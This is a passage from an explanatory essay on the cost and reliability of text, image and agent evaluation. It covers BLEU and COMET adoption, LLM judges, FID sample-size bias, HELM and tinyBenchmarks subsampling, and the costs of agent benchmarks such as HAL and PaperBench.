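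Models have changed quickly since then. Yotta Labs reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna replaced the corresponding GPT-5.6 models at half the price. A research group would want to switch, but scores from the old and new judges are not comparable. To compare a new system with 20 earlier ones, the group would have to judge all 20 again. In the summary example, that would cost $1,600 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $20 with Luna, if someone had kept the old outputs.

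A small local metric avoids this because its weights do not change and it involves no random sampling. Anyone can download it and get the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. It can still be wrong, but its errors are consistent across systems and years, which makes them easier to study.

An open language model is a compromise that Kocmi and Federmann recommended. Researchers can save its weights, publish the prompt and remove most of the randomness by always choosing the most probable answer. Qwen3-32B, the better judge on four of Ryan and colleagues' five tasks, needs about 64 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 16 GB and fit on a consumer GPU with 24 GB, but researchers would need to check that this smaller version agrees with human ratings as well as the original does.

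## 2020 to 2025: which metrics researchers used

People who build smaller metrics often assume that researchers don't use better ones because they take too much compute. Kamal Eddine and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a metric has to be reliable and not need too much compute before researchers will adopt it. A year later Grünwald and colleagues suggested that slow metrics are "a potential reason" why BLEU still dominates. If they are right, a version of COMET that needs a tenth of the compute could improve evaluation across the field, but it will change very little if researchers keep BLEU for other reasons.

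Grünwald and colleagues cited a review of translation papers in support. The review documents BLEU's dominance, but the reviewers did not attribute it to the cost of other metrics.

### 769 translation papers

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing at least two translation systems. Of these papers, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share using BLEU alone was 82.1%.

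During the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that agreed better with human judgments than BLEU did. Excluding the papers that introduced them, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences, and only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers. Compute requirements cannot explain most of this, because BERTScore and its successors arrived only at the end of the decade, and most of the 108 probably needed little compute. Few researchers used chrF, which certainly needed little.

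Marie and colleagues guessed that authors also use BLEU because they want to compare their scores with earlier papers and feel they know what a gain of one BLEU point means. Reviewers may ask for it too. One reviewer in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of authors who had reported METEOR, another word-matching metric, without BLEU.

Before 2015 researchers rarely copied a rival system's score from an earlier paper, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 did so. Researchers can copy a published BLEU score without running anything, but to compute a COMET score for the same system they need its translations. If nobody saved those, they have to run the system again or even retrain it. Publishing the translations would avoid this extra computation, which a faster COMET would not reduce.

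Scores copied from earlier papers are often not comparable. Marie and colleagues scored one system's Chinese-to-English translations after preparing the text in several common ways, and BLEU ranged from 36.6 to 39.5.

### 14,171 papers, read by language models

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, studied a much larger set, all 14,171 main-conference papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. NLG stands for natural language generation. Three open language models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper, and the researchers used the majority answer. A fourth model then checked the papers on generation against their full text. Yang and colleagues report a total cost of about $50, or a third of a cent per paper.

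They left out tasks such as code generation and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks. This left 3,334 papers.

To test the extraction, 11 researchers annotated 110 papers that the models had classified as research on generation. Two people read each paper, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Question about the paper | Two people agreed | Models agreed with the people's final answer |
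|---|---|---|
| Does it generate text? | 82% | 77% |
| Does it use automatic metrics? | 80% | 75% |
| Does it use an LLM judge? | 89% | 95% |
| Does it include human evaluation? | 92% | 90% |

The models therefore did about as well as a second person. Nearly all their errors were false positives. People confirmed 84% of the papers that the models had marked as using a judge and 75% of those marked as including human evaluation. Most of the mistakes on automatic metrics and human evaluation came from papers that the annotators did not regard as research on generation, and the later restriction to 30 tasks removed many of these papers. In a separate check of 120 papers that the models had rejected, both annotators agreed with 117 of the rejections.

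### BLEU declines and judges arrive

| Method | Papers counted | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | translation | 88.6% (2020) | 61.8% |
| COMET | translation | not given | 39.0% |
| Any automatic metric | all 3,334 | about 95% | about 95% |
| LLM judge | all 3,334 | under 1% (before 2023) | 46% |
| Human evaluation | all 3,334 | 51% | 43% |

BLEU appeared in 81.5% of translation papers from 2020 to 2025, though its share fell steeply over that period. COMET has been the second most common metric for translation since 2022. Larger related metrics remain rare, with xCOMET in 18 papers in 2025 and MetricX in 12.

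The rise of judges is much too large to be an extraction error. Their lead over human evaluation is less certain, because it is only three percentage points and the models' error rate was higher than that. Yang and colleagues also warn that the models may have counted some trained metrics as judges.

These figures count every paper that used BLEU at all, so they don't show how many authors still rely on it alone, which is more harmful. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 61 practitioners, and 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. Since BLEU takes almost no effort or compute to add, it may stay in results tables long after authors have stopped trusting it.

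### How many papers check their judge

Yang and colleagues report two figures, 16% and less than 8%, for the share of papers that validated an LLM judge against human ratings. Both are correct, but they have different denominators.

| Papers counted | Share that compared a judge with human ratings |
|---|---|
| All 3,334 papers, 2020 to 2025 | 7.6% (254 papers) |
| All papers from 2025 | 16% |
| The 679 papers that used a judge | 37.4% |
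| The 433 papers that used a judge and human evaluation | 58.7% |

The lowest figure includes three years in which almost no papers used a judge, so there was little to validate. The 37.4% figure is the most informative. The rate had not improved by 2025, when 46% of all papers used a judge and 16% validated one, or about 35% of the papers that used one.

Some of the remaining authors may have relied on a validation that someone else had published. But 179 papers had both kinds of rating and never compared them, and 76.3% of these (about 137) had applied at least one criterion to both. A few lines of code would have been enough to compute a correlation for these papers.

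Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, blames the research culture for such omissions. Many people feel they must publish a lot of papers, and reviewers often care little whether an evaluation is valid, which encourages "quick and dirty" work.

The missing checks matter because judges agree with people more on some qualities than on others. Yang and colleagues collected published comparisons from 70 papers and found moderately high median correlations between judges and people on overall quality, but only about 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence.

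### Is COMET too expensive?

Scoring an ordinary test set of 3,000 sentences with COMET costs about 4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. In *PyMarian*, Gowda, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2024) timed COMET-22 on 364,200 translations. The standard program took 3,772 seconds on one GPU, and their faster version took 676. At the standard speed, 3,000 sentences take about 31 seconds, plus 38 seconds to load the model.

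Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, found that COMET took one to two minutes per language pair on a consumer GPU and 28 to 38 minutes on a CPU. Even the longer time is a weak reason to leave COMET out of a finished paper.

In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 50% of practitioners put expert annotators among the three resources that most limited their evaluations, and 37% put crowdsourcing costs there. Compute was among the least frequently chosen. Existing standards and practices were among the top three influences on evaluation for 55% of respondents. However, most respondents were researchers in rich countries working on English, so the survey probably missed many people for whom compute is scarce.

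Researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose a metric. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from 2023 and found no rationale for 76.9% of the metrics used. For another 10.3%, the stated reason was to follow previous work. Researchers cited a metric's correlation with human judgment to justify only five of more than 600 uses.

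### Habit, languages and software

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, attribute BLEU's long dominance to adequate performance, robustness to new languages, simplicity, understandability and inertia. They think some researchers still report it because they don't have a sense of how much a score difference on a newer metric means. To help, they compared metrics with human judgments on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. Gains of 2.34 BLEU points and 0.56 COMET-22 points, both on 100-point scales, each matched the human preference about 80% of the time.

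They also found that people agreed with a 2-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Developers therefore have good reason to keep using BLEU to track daily changes, but not to claim that their system beats another group's.

Language coverage is a stronger reason to use BLEU, but it applies to fewer papers, since many that use BLEU study German or Chinese, which COMET covers well. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) notes that neural metrics usually learn from only a few dozen languages, so BLEU and chrF still have a large role in other languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) counts a translation as usable if it scores above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, a variant of chrF, and also reports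 COMET and BERTScore. LLM judges have the same weakness. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) mentions a group that avoided them because they were unreliable in low-resource languages.

Software versions can also change the scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that an outdated version of Python installs an old version of COMET without warning. The old version scored one system's English-to-German translations at 0.796 instead of 0.837. At least 12% of the papers they checked did not name the COMET model they had used, so nobody could reproduce those scores exactly.

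COMET also misses errors that BLEU would catch. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced German translations with empty lines, the average COMET score was 0.335. When they replaced Russian text with Ukrainian, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. They recommend running BLEU or chrF alongside COMET to detect such failures, so some of BLEU's remaining use is good practice.

### Judges spread despite their price

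The spread of LLM judges is the strongest evidence that cost is not the main reason researchers choose a metric. A frontier model can cost almost 300 times as much per text as a local neural metric, and BLEU is practically free. Yet LLM judges went from almost no papers to nearly half in about three years. They should have spread more slowly than BERTScore or COMET if price per score decided what researchers use.

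LLM judges spread most where the existing metrics were weakest. Their use grew quickly in dialogue, summarization and question answering, but was negligible in translation until 2025. Judges can rate qualities such as helpfulness, for which word matching is useless. They can also work without a human-written reference, which helps because, as Reiter points out, comparing an output with a reference makes little sense once the output may be better.

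Researchers can also call an LLM judge over the internet without owning a GPU, an advantage that the price per score leaves out. xCOMET-XXL, by contrast, needs a GPU with 24 GB of memory. A lack of hardware may therefore keep some researchers from using the largest metrics, even though the cost of running COMET deters very few.

The price of human evaluation may be the more relevant comparison for LLM judges. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes expert review as slow and expensive, and judges as the response to that bottleneck. Saha and colleagues give $5 as a typical price for one human judgment. At that rate, the 4,000 ratings in the earlier summary example would cost $20,000, compared with $80 using Claude Fable 5.2. A judge would therefore save money for a researcher who had planned to hire annotators, but would be an extra expense for one who had planned to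 run ROUGE.

The adoption figures only partly support this. The share of papers using human evaluation fell by 8 percentage points while the share using judges rose by about 46, so even if judges caused the entire fall, only about one in six papers with a judge would have used it to replace people. In a regression that adjusted for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one. Judges may still have replaced some human evaluation, since careful groups may do more of every kind of evaluation, and a paper that still reports human ratings may have collected far fewer of them. But most researchers who used a judge in 2025 probably would not have paid for human evaluation otherwise.

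### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could test several of these explanations with the annotations that Marie and colleagues published, which record the metrics in each paper and whether its authors copied scores from earlier papers. If researchers keep using BLEU so that they can compare their results with earlier ones, papers that use only BLEU should contain copied scores more often than other papers.

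In 2024, Gowda and colleagues released a version of COMET-22 that was up to 5.6 times faster on one GPU, with almost identical scores. If speed had been the obstacle to using COMET, its share should have grown faster after that release than before, especially among university groups with few GPUs. Yang and colleagues have released their data, so someone could add each paper's affiliations and check. Counting the use of distilled versions such as COMETINHO would be harder, because so many papers do not name the COMET model they used.

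A new survey could ask researchers who reported only BLEU whether a faster program, saved translations from rival systems, or an insistent reviewer would have led them to add another metric. The most useful answers would come from people working on languages that COMET does not cover and from groups without GPUs, whom the 2022 survey mostly missed.

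## 2022 to 2024: scoring fewer outputs

Testing a model on fewer outputs reduces the compute needed to generate them as well as to score them, whereas a smaller metric reduces only the compute for scoring. Image researchers faced the problem of generation early, because their standard metric takes seconds to compute but usually needs 50,000 generated images. From 2022, language model benchmarks also began to need a lot of compute for generation, and researchers started looking for the smallest set of questions that would still rank models correctly.

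### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017, compares a large set of generated images with real ones. A lower score is better. It works as follows:

1. Run Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, over the generated images. It turns each image into 2,048 numbers, called features.
2. Compute the mean of each feature, μg, and the covariance Σg, a table of how each pair of features varies together.
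3. Do the same for the real images to get μr and Σr.
4. Compute the distance between the two sets of statistics.

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 4 and 1.5, the FID is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

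Once the features exist, the calculation takes almost no compute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, timed several versions of it on 50,000 images, and each averaged two seconds or less. Generating the images can take weeks. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) reports that an early diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many passes through a network, needed about 20 hours on one consumer GPU to make 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, and would have needed nearly 1,000 hours at 256 × 256. On a card that draws about 250 watts, 1,000 hours would use about 250 kWh, compared with the 27 kWh that Strubell and colleagues estimated for training the base Transformer once.

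An older kind of generator that needs only one pass per image made the small images in under a minute. Some recent diffusion models also need only one pass, so the number of images affects their generation time much less.

### Why a small sample looks worse

Suppose a generator is perfect, so that its FID should be zero. The means and covariances of n generated images will still miss the true values slightly by chance. The formula squares the misses in the means, so they add up instead of cancelling out. For one feature with standard deviation σ, the squared miss averages σ²/n. The covariance table has about 2.1 million different entries, and errors in these add much more. The expected score is therefore too high by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n:

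FIDₙ ≈ FID + K/n

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) tested this by treating real photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, as if a model had generated them. They compared these photographs with the full training set of 1.2 million images they came from.

| Images | FID | FID × number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
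| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The last column is nearly constant, so almost the whole score is bias. A researcher who compared one model's score on 10,000 images with another's on 50,000 could mistake the effect of sample size for a large difference in quality.

Using the same number of images for every model does not fully solve this, because K depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, trained two copies of the same design, and which copy had the better FID depended on the number of images. They proposed computing the score at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. The figures for 10,000 and 30,000 real images are enough for a rough version:

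K = (4.13 − 1.37) / (1/10,000 − 1/30,000) = 41,400

FID = 4.13 − 41,400/10,000 = −0.01

Chong and Forsyth fit a line through 15 scores from one pool of images and call the extrapolated score FID∞. Here it is almost exactly zero, which is the correct value.

Chen and colleagues developed two more accurate corrections. VALE₂ also removes the part of the bias that shrinks with 1/n², and gives less weight to noisier scores. RTD estimates the correction terms directly from separate batches of images. The researchers tested the methods on seven ImageNet generators and measured the error against a reference score computed from 300,000 images. The table gives the average error.

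| Images | Plain FID | FID∞ | VALE₂ | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

VALE₂ with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000, so it needs 80% fewer generated images. RTD is the most accurate metric with 50,000 images but is useless with 10,000.

The error in plain FID hardly differed between the seven generators. Its standard deviation across them was 0.03 at 50,000 images and 0.13 at 10,000, so most of the error would cancel in a comparison at the same sample size. A researcher who only wants to know which of two similar models is better could often use plain FID on 10,000 images, provided their scores differ by well over 0.13.

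### Metrics that need fewer images

Other metrics avoid the covariance table. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists and proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which has one. Few researchers adopted KID, and Chong and Forsyth thought this was probably because its scores vary a lot from sample to sample.

Google DeepMind introduced the Monge Inception Distance in *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The metric projects the features of all images onto a random direction, which gives one number per image. It then sorts the generated and real numbers separately, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. If the generated images give 1, 4 and 6 and the real ones 2, 4 and 9, the average is (1 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3.3. The final score is the average over 100 to 1,000 directions.

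With 5,000 images, this metric reliably separated real from generated images, while FID needed more than 10,000. It is also over 100 times faster to compute than FID, but that saves only seconds. Generating a tenth of the images saves 90% of the generation time. Other metrics may offer the same saving, since a version of KID's method did as well at putting five stages of one model's training in the right order. Berthet and colleagues tested the new metric on statistical tasks like these, so their results do not establish that it agrees with people about which images look better.

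Vashist and colleagues propose a metric with two separate scores. The realism score is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and the variety score is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. The realism score of real photographs was 10.59 with 10,000 images and 10.61 with 50,000, so a small sample is enough for this score. The variety score fell from 10.57 to 9.56 over the same increase, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. Researchers can therefore compare variety scores only at the same sample size.

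### FID in 2026

FID was still the default metric in 2026, although it has trouble distinguishing the best models. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that ImageNet's own validation photographs score 1.68, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. They trained a generator to minimise FID directly and reached 0.72. People can still easily tell such images from photographs.

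*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists the main alternatives. Some replace Inception with a newer network such as DINOv2, whose features agree better with human judgments. Others replace the distance formula, as KID does. A better network can make the score more meaningful, but it does not remove the bias from small samples. In Chen and colleagues' tests with DINOv2 features, the plain score was about 7 points too high at 50,000 images.

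Generating more images also cannot remove random variation between training runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image model 25 times with different random seeds and scored each version on 10 sets of images. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.44 between versions but only 0.14 between sets of images from the same version. Generating ten times as many images would reduce only the 0.14. Dufour and colleagues recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting results for several training runs. Few groups can afford to retrain a large model for an error bar, so a cautious reader would ignore small differences.

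### HELM

In November 2022 a Stanford group released HELM, a benchmark that tests language models on many kinds of task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines a scenario as a combination of task, domain and language, such as answering questions about a certain kind of English text. HELM had 16 core scenarios and measured seven qualities, including accuracy.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the costs of the initial tests, which covered 30 models and 42 scenarios. Testing a model through a company's API cost from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for AI21's 178-billion-parameter J1-Jumbo. Open models took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each, or $1,080 to $8,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. The total was about $100,000. Checking a short answer against the correct one takes almost no compute, so a more efficient metric would have saved very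 little of this.

Evaluation takes even more compute when researchers test a model repeatedly during training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia language models so that others could study how abilities develop. *Pythia* (2023) describes 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints saved for each model, or 2,464 in all.

Testing all 154 checkpoints of one model takes more compute than training it if each test uses more than 0.65% of the training compute. Even at 540 GPU-hours per test, the lowest figure for an open model on HELM, 154 tests would take 83,160 GPU-hours and cost $166,000. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) warned in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that evaluating checkpoints can take more compute than pretraining. This is most likely for small models, which take little compute to train and use a GPU inefficiently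 when they answer a few questions at a time.

Researchers can skip most of a model's checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how Pythia models learn to handle ambiguous words. It ran all 154 checkpoints only for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 20 for each of the others.

### How much 100 questions can tell

They can also ask each model fewer questions. If a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n random ones has a standard error of

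√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 70% of questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, with 100 questions. With 10,000 questions it is 0.46 points, so a hundred times as many questions makes the error only ten times smaller.

The table also compares two models whose true scores differ by two points, assuming that on a fifth of the questions one model is right and the other wrong. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one example of an error that a model makes once in 1,000 answers.

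| Questions | 95% range for a 70% model | Better model scores higher | Chance of seeing the rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% to 79% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 92% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 69% to 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A hundred questions are enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but barely better than chance for ranking two models of similar quality. They are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. A model that makes no dangerous mistakes in 100 answers could still make them in up to 3% of cases.

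### Flash-HELM

Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the published HELM results of 37 models to test how far they could shrink the benchmark. With a tenth of the questions per scenario, the ranking stayed almost the same. With 1/400 of the questions, the models still fell into roughly the same small groups. Dropping whole scenarios changed the ranking much more, because models are good at different tasks.

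Adjacent models in HELM's ranking often swapped places even when Perlitz and colleagues used every question. A quarter of the compute kept the error rate below 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth was enough for models much further apart. HELM's full set of questions was therefore larger than most comparisons needed, but too small to rank the closest models reliably.

HELM also ran each question with three different prompts, each containing its own worked examples. Perlitz and colleagues found that spreading the same number of calls over more questions, with one randomly chosen prompt each, gave more reliable rankings. Asking 1,000 questions three times provides less information than asking 3,000 questions once, because the three answers to one question tend to agree.

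Their cheaper procedure, Flash-HELM, spends more compute on models that seem to be near the top:

1. Test the new model on 20 questions per scenario and work out its rank among the models already tested.
2. Subtract the typical error in rank for that sample size, which gives the best place the model could plausibly deserve.
3. Stop if that place is still in the group for which this sample size is precise enough. The lowest group, for example, is rank 20 and below.
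4. Otherwise, repeat with 50, 200 and 1,000 questions, and finally with all of them.

Suppose the typical error at 20 questions is six places. A model ranked 30th could at best be 24th, so the test stops. A model ranked 23rd could be 17th, so the test continues to 50 questions.

On seven models that Perlitz and colleagues had not used to design it, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less compute. It saves the most on weak models. The best model still has to answer every question, so Flash-HELM does little for a lab that wants to prove its model ranks first. It helps most with the many small decisions in development, such as discarding a bad candidate.

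### tinyBenchmarks

Flash-HELM picks its questions at random. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, choose them instead, using item response theory, a method that designers of exams such as the SAT use. It describes each model by an ability θ and each question by two numbers, α and β. The chance that the model answers correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αθ + β))

A higher β makes the question harder, and a higher α makes the chance of success rise more steeply with ability. In tinyBenchmarks, θ and α are lists of numbers, so a model can be strong in one skill and weak in another. The table uses a single ability and three invented questions.

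| Question | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (α = 1, β = −2) | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Medium (α = 1, β = 0) | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Hard (α = 2, β = 3) | 5% | 27% | 73% |

The hard question separates the two stronger models best, and the easy one hardly separates any of the models. Suppose a new model answers only these two questions, getting the easy one right and the hard one wrong. The ability that makes this result most likely is θ = 0.08. At that ability, the model has a 52% chance of answering the medium question correctly, so its estimated score on all three is (1 + 0 + 0.52)/3 = 51%.

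Maia Polo and colleagues do the same on a larger scale:

1. Collect the published right and wrong answers of many models. For MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, they had 395 models and used three quarters of them.
2. Estimate α and β for every question.
3. Group questions with similar values into 100 clusters and keep the most central question in each.
4. Give the new model those 100 questions, and weight each answer by the size of its cluster.
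5. Combine this weighted score with the score that the formula predicts for all the questions.

The estimate was within about two percentage points of the full MMLU score on average, and within four for nearly every model. The test uses 140 times fewer questions, but most of that saving comes from random sampling alone. For a model that gets 70% right, a score from 100 random questions would be off by 3.7 points on average, and reducing that error to two points would take about 340 questions. Choosing the questions well therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of three or four. A group without access to other models' answers could get the same accuracy by asking a few hundred random questions.

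The method saves more when each answer is expensive to score. AlpacaEval 2.0 has only 805 questions, but GPT-4 judges every answer. Using 100 of the questions again gave an error of about two points. The savings are much smaller for agents, which may take many steps on each task.

### Models unlike the ones used to choose the questions

The formula predicts how a model would answer questions that the model was not given, so it works only if the new model resembles the old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this with 40 models specialised for fields such as code, biology and finance. Their method of selecting questions became only slightly less accurate, but a simpler method that grouped questions by which models had answered them correctly became clearly worse.

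Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones, and for models far more capable than any in their data. Their test on newer models does not settle this, because it used the most recent quarter of the models on a leaderboard in early 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. When a new model answers nearly everything correctly, most of the 100 questions no longer distinguish it from competing models. They recommend updating the questions and estimates regularly, which means continuing to run full tests on new models.

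The formula also doesn't help with rare errors, because it predicts the missing answers from a model's general ability. A strong model may fail unexpectedly on one kind of question for reasons unrelated to that ability.

A short public list of questions is also easier to cheat on. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models deliberately overfitted to HELM Lite, a shorter version of HELM. Some of them got strong scores without any general ability. A developer could do this to a tiny benchmark by leaking only 100 answers into the training data, and such a leak could also happen by accident. Drawing a new random sample of questions for each test makes this harder but requires a somewhat larger sample.

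## 2024 to 2026: agents and repeated runs

Asking 100 questions instead of 14,000 works well when a benchmark has thousands of short questions. But many newer benchmarks have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, and each task is a long piece of work for an agent. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing a file, then reads the result and chooses its next step. A program called the scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools.

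Every step an agent takes needs at least one call to the model, which usually has to process the record of all earlier steps again, so a single attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Scoring often takes almost no compute, as on HELM, in this case because a program such as a test suite can check the outcome. Providers do not publish how much energy these attempts use, so the known costs are in dollars.

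### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Its 21,730 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours but did not reduce the cost.

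The price depends heavily on the benchmark. One pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average. One pass through Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

The model and scaffold matter even more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the costs of 242 runs from the leaderboard. The median run on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost $140. The most expensive cost $2,829, or $17 per question, before any discount for cached input. On a set of 50 software bugs, the cost per bug ranged from $0.08 to $32.

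### Nine times the price for the same accuracy

More expensive runs often scored no better. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and completed 42%. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the two agents may be equally good. On GAIA, Hugging Face reports that the most expensive run, by a general-purpose agent using OpenAI's o3, answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another agent answered 57.6% correctly for $1,686.

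Kapoor and colleagues also ran four models with less and more reasoning before each action. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. They write in their abstract that it reduced accuracy in most runs, a slight overstatement because the 21 include ties. The higher setting was also modest, at 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models. But on six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate.

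These results justify publishing the cost beside every score. Most of the comparisons change the model or the scaffold along with the spending, so an agent may still gain from a larger budget.

### PaperBench and the price of the judge

Scoring can be expensive when no program can check the work. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without access to the original code. For each paper, they worked with one of its authors to write yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the code implements a certain method or the results match a certain claim. There are 8,316 criteria in all, and the final score is the weighted share that the agent meets.

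Each attempt by OpenAI's o1 ran for 12 hours and cost about $400, so 20 attempts cost about $8,000. A language model then judged each criterion separately, rereading the paper and the relevant files each time. This used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per paper.

Starace and colleagues tested several judges on attempts that experts had graded by hand. They scored the judges by F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and was 0.49 for random guessing. The last column of the table gives the judge's share of the total cost, which includes the $8,000 for the attempts.

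| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper | Cost for 20 papers | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $160 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $1,320 | 14% |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $1,440 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $2,400 | 23% |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $16,600 | 67% |
| Human expert, 12 hours at $100 | reference | $1,200 | $24,000 | 75% |

With o1 as the judge, grading costs twice as much as producing the attempts. Replacing it with o3-mini saves $15,280 and lowers F1 by 0.01. Replacing o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini would save another $1,160, an eighth of the remaining bill. But the scores would be little better than guesses, which would waste the $8,000 spent on the attempts. It is therefore worth looking hard for a cheaper judge while grading is most of the bill, and favoring accuracy once grading is a small part of it.

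At late 2026 prices, without discounts for cached input, grading all 20 papers would cost about $120 with GPT-6 Luna, $2,400 with GPT-6 Sol and $12,000 with GPT-6 Astra. The expert grades are public, so a group could use them to check whether Luna is accurate enough before paying for a more expensive model.

Starace and colleagues also tried two ways to make the whole test cheaper. The first merged the most detailed criteria into broader ones. This cut the grading cost tenfold on one attempt with little change in its score, but the judge sometimes did badly on others. At o3-mini's price, it would save at most 13% of the total cost. The second was a reduced version called PaperBench Code-Dev, which checks whether the code looks right without running it. It costs about $4,000 for the attempts and $200 for grading. However, o1's scores on it had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on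 the full test, and the grading was less reliable, since o3-mini agreed with the experts less often on criteria about code (F1 of 0.72) than on the others.

### Why one run is weak evidence

An agent that makes one unlucky choice early may never recover, so its results vary from run to run. When o1 tried to replicate the same paper three times, it scored 45%, 23% and 10%. Its average over all 20 papers varied much less, at 13.2% with a standard error of 0.3 points. One run per task can therefore be enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but it is a poor measure of performance on any single task.

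Small benchmarks give the average less protection. If an agent has a chance pᵢ of solving task i, and a researcher runs n tasks k times each, the run-to-run standard error of the score is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / k) / n

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and an agent always solves 10 of them, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its expected score is 40%, with a standard error of 4.5 points for one run and 1.6 points for the mean of eight runs. If two agents like this are run once each, a five-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

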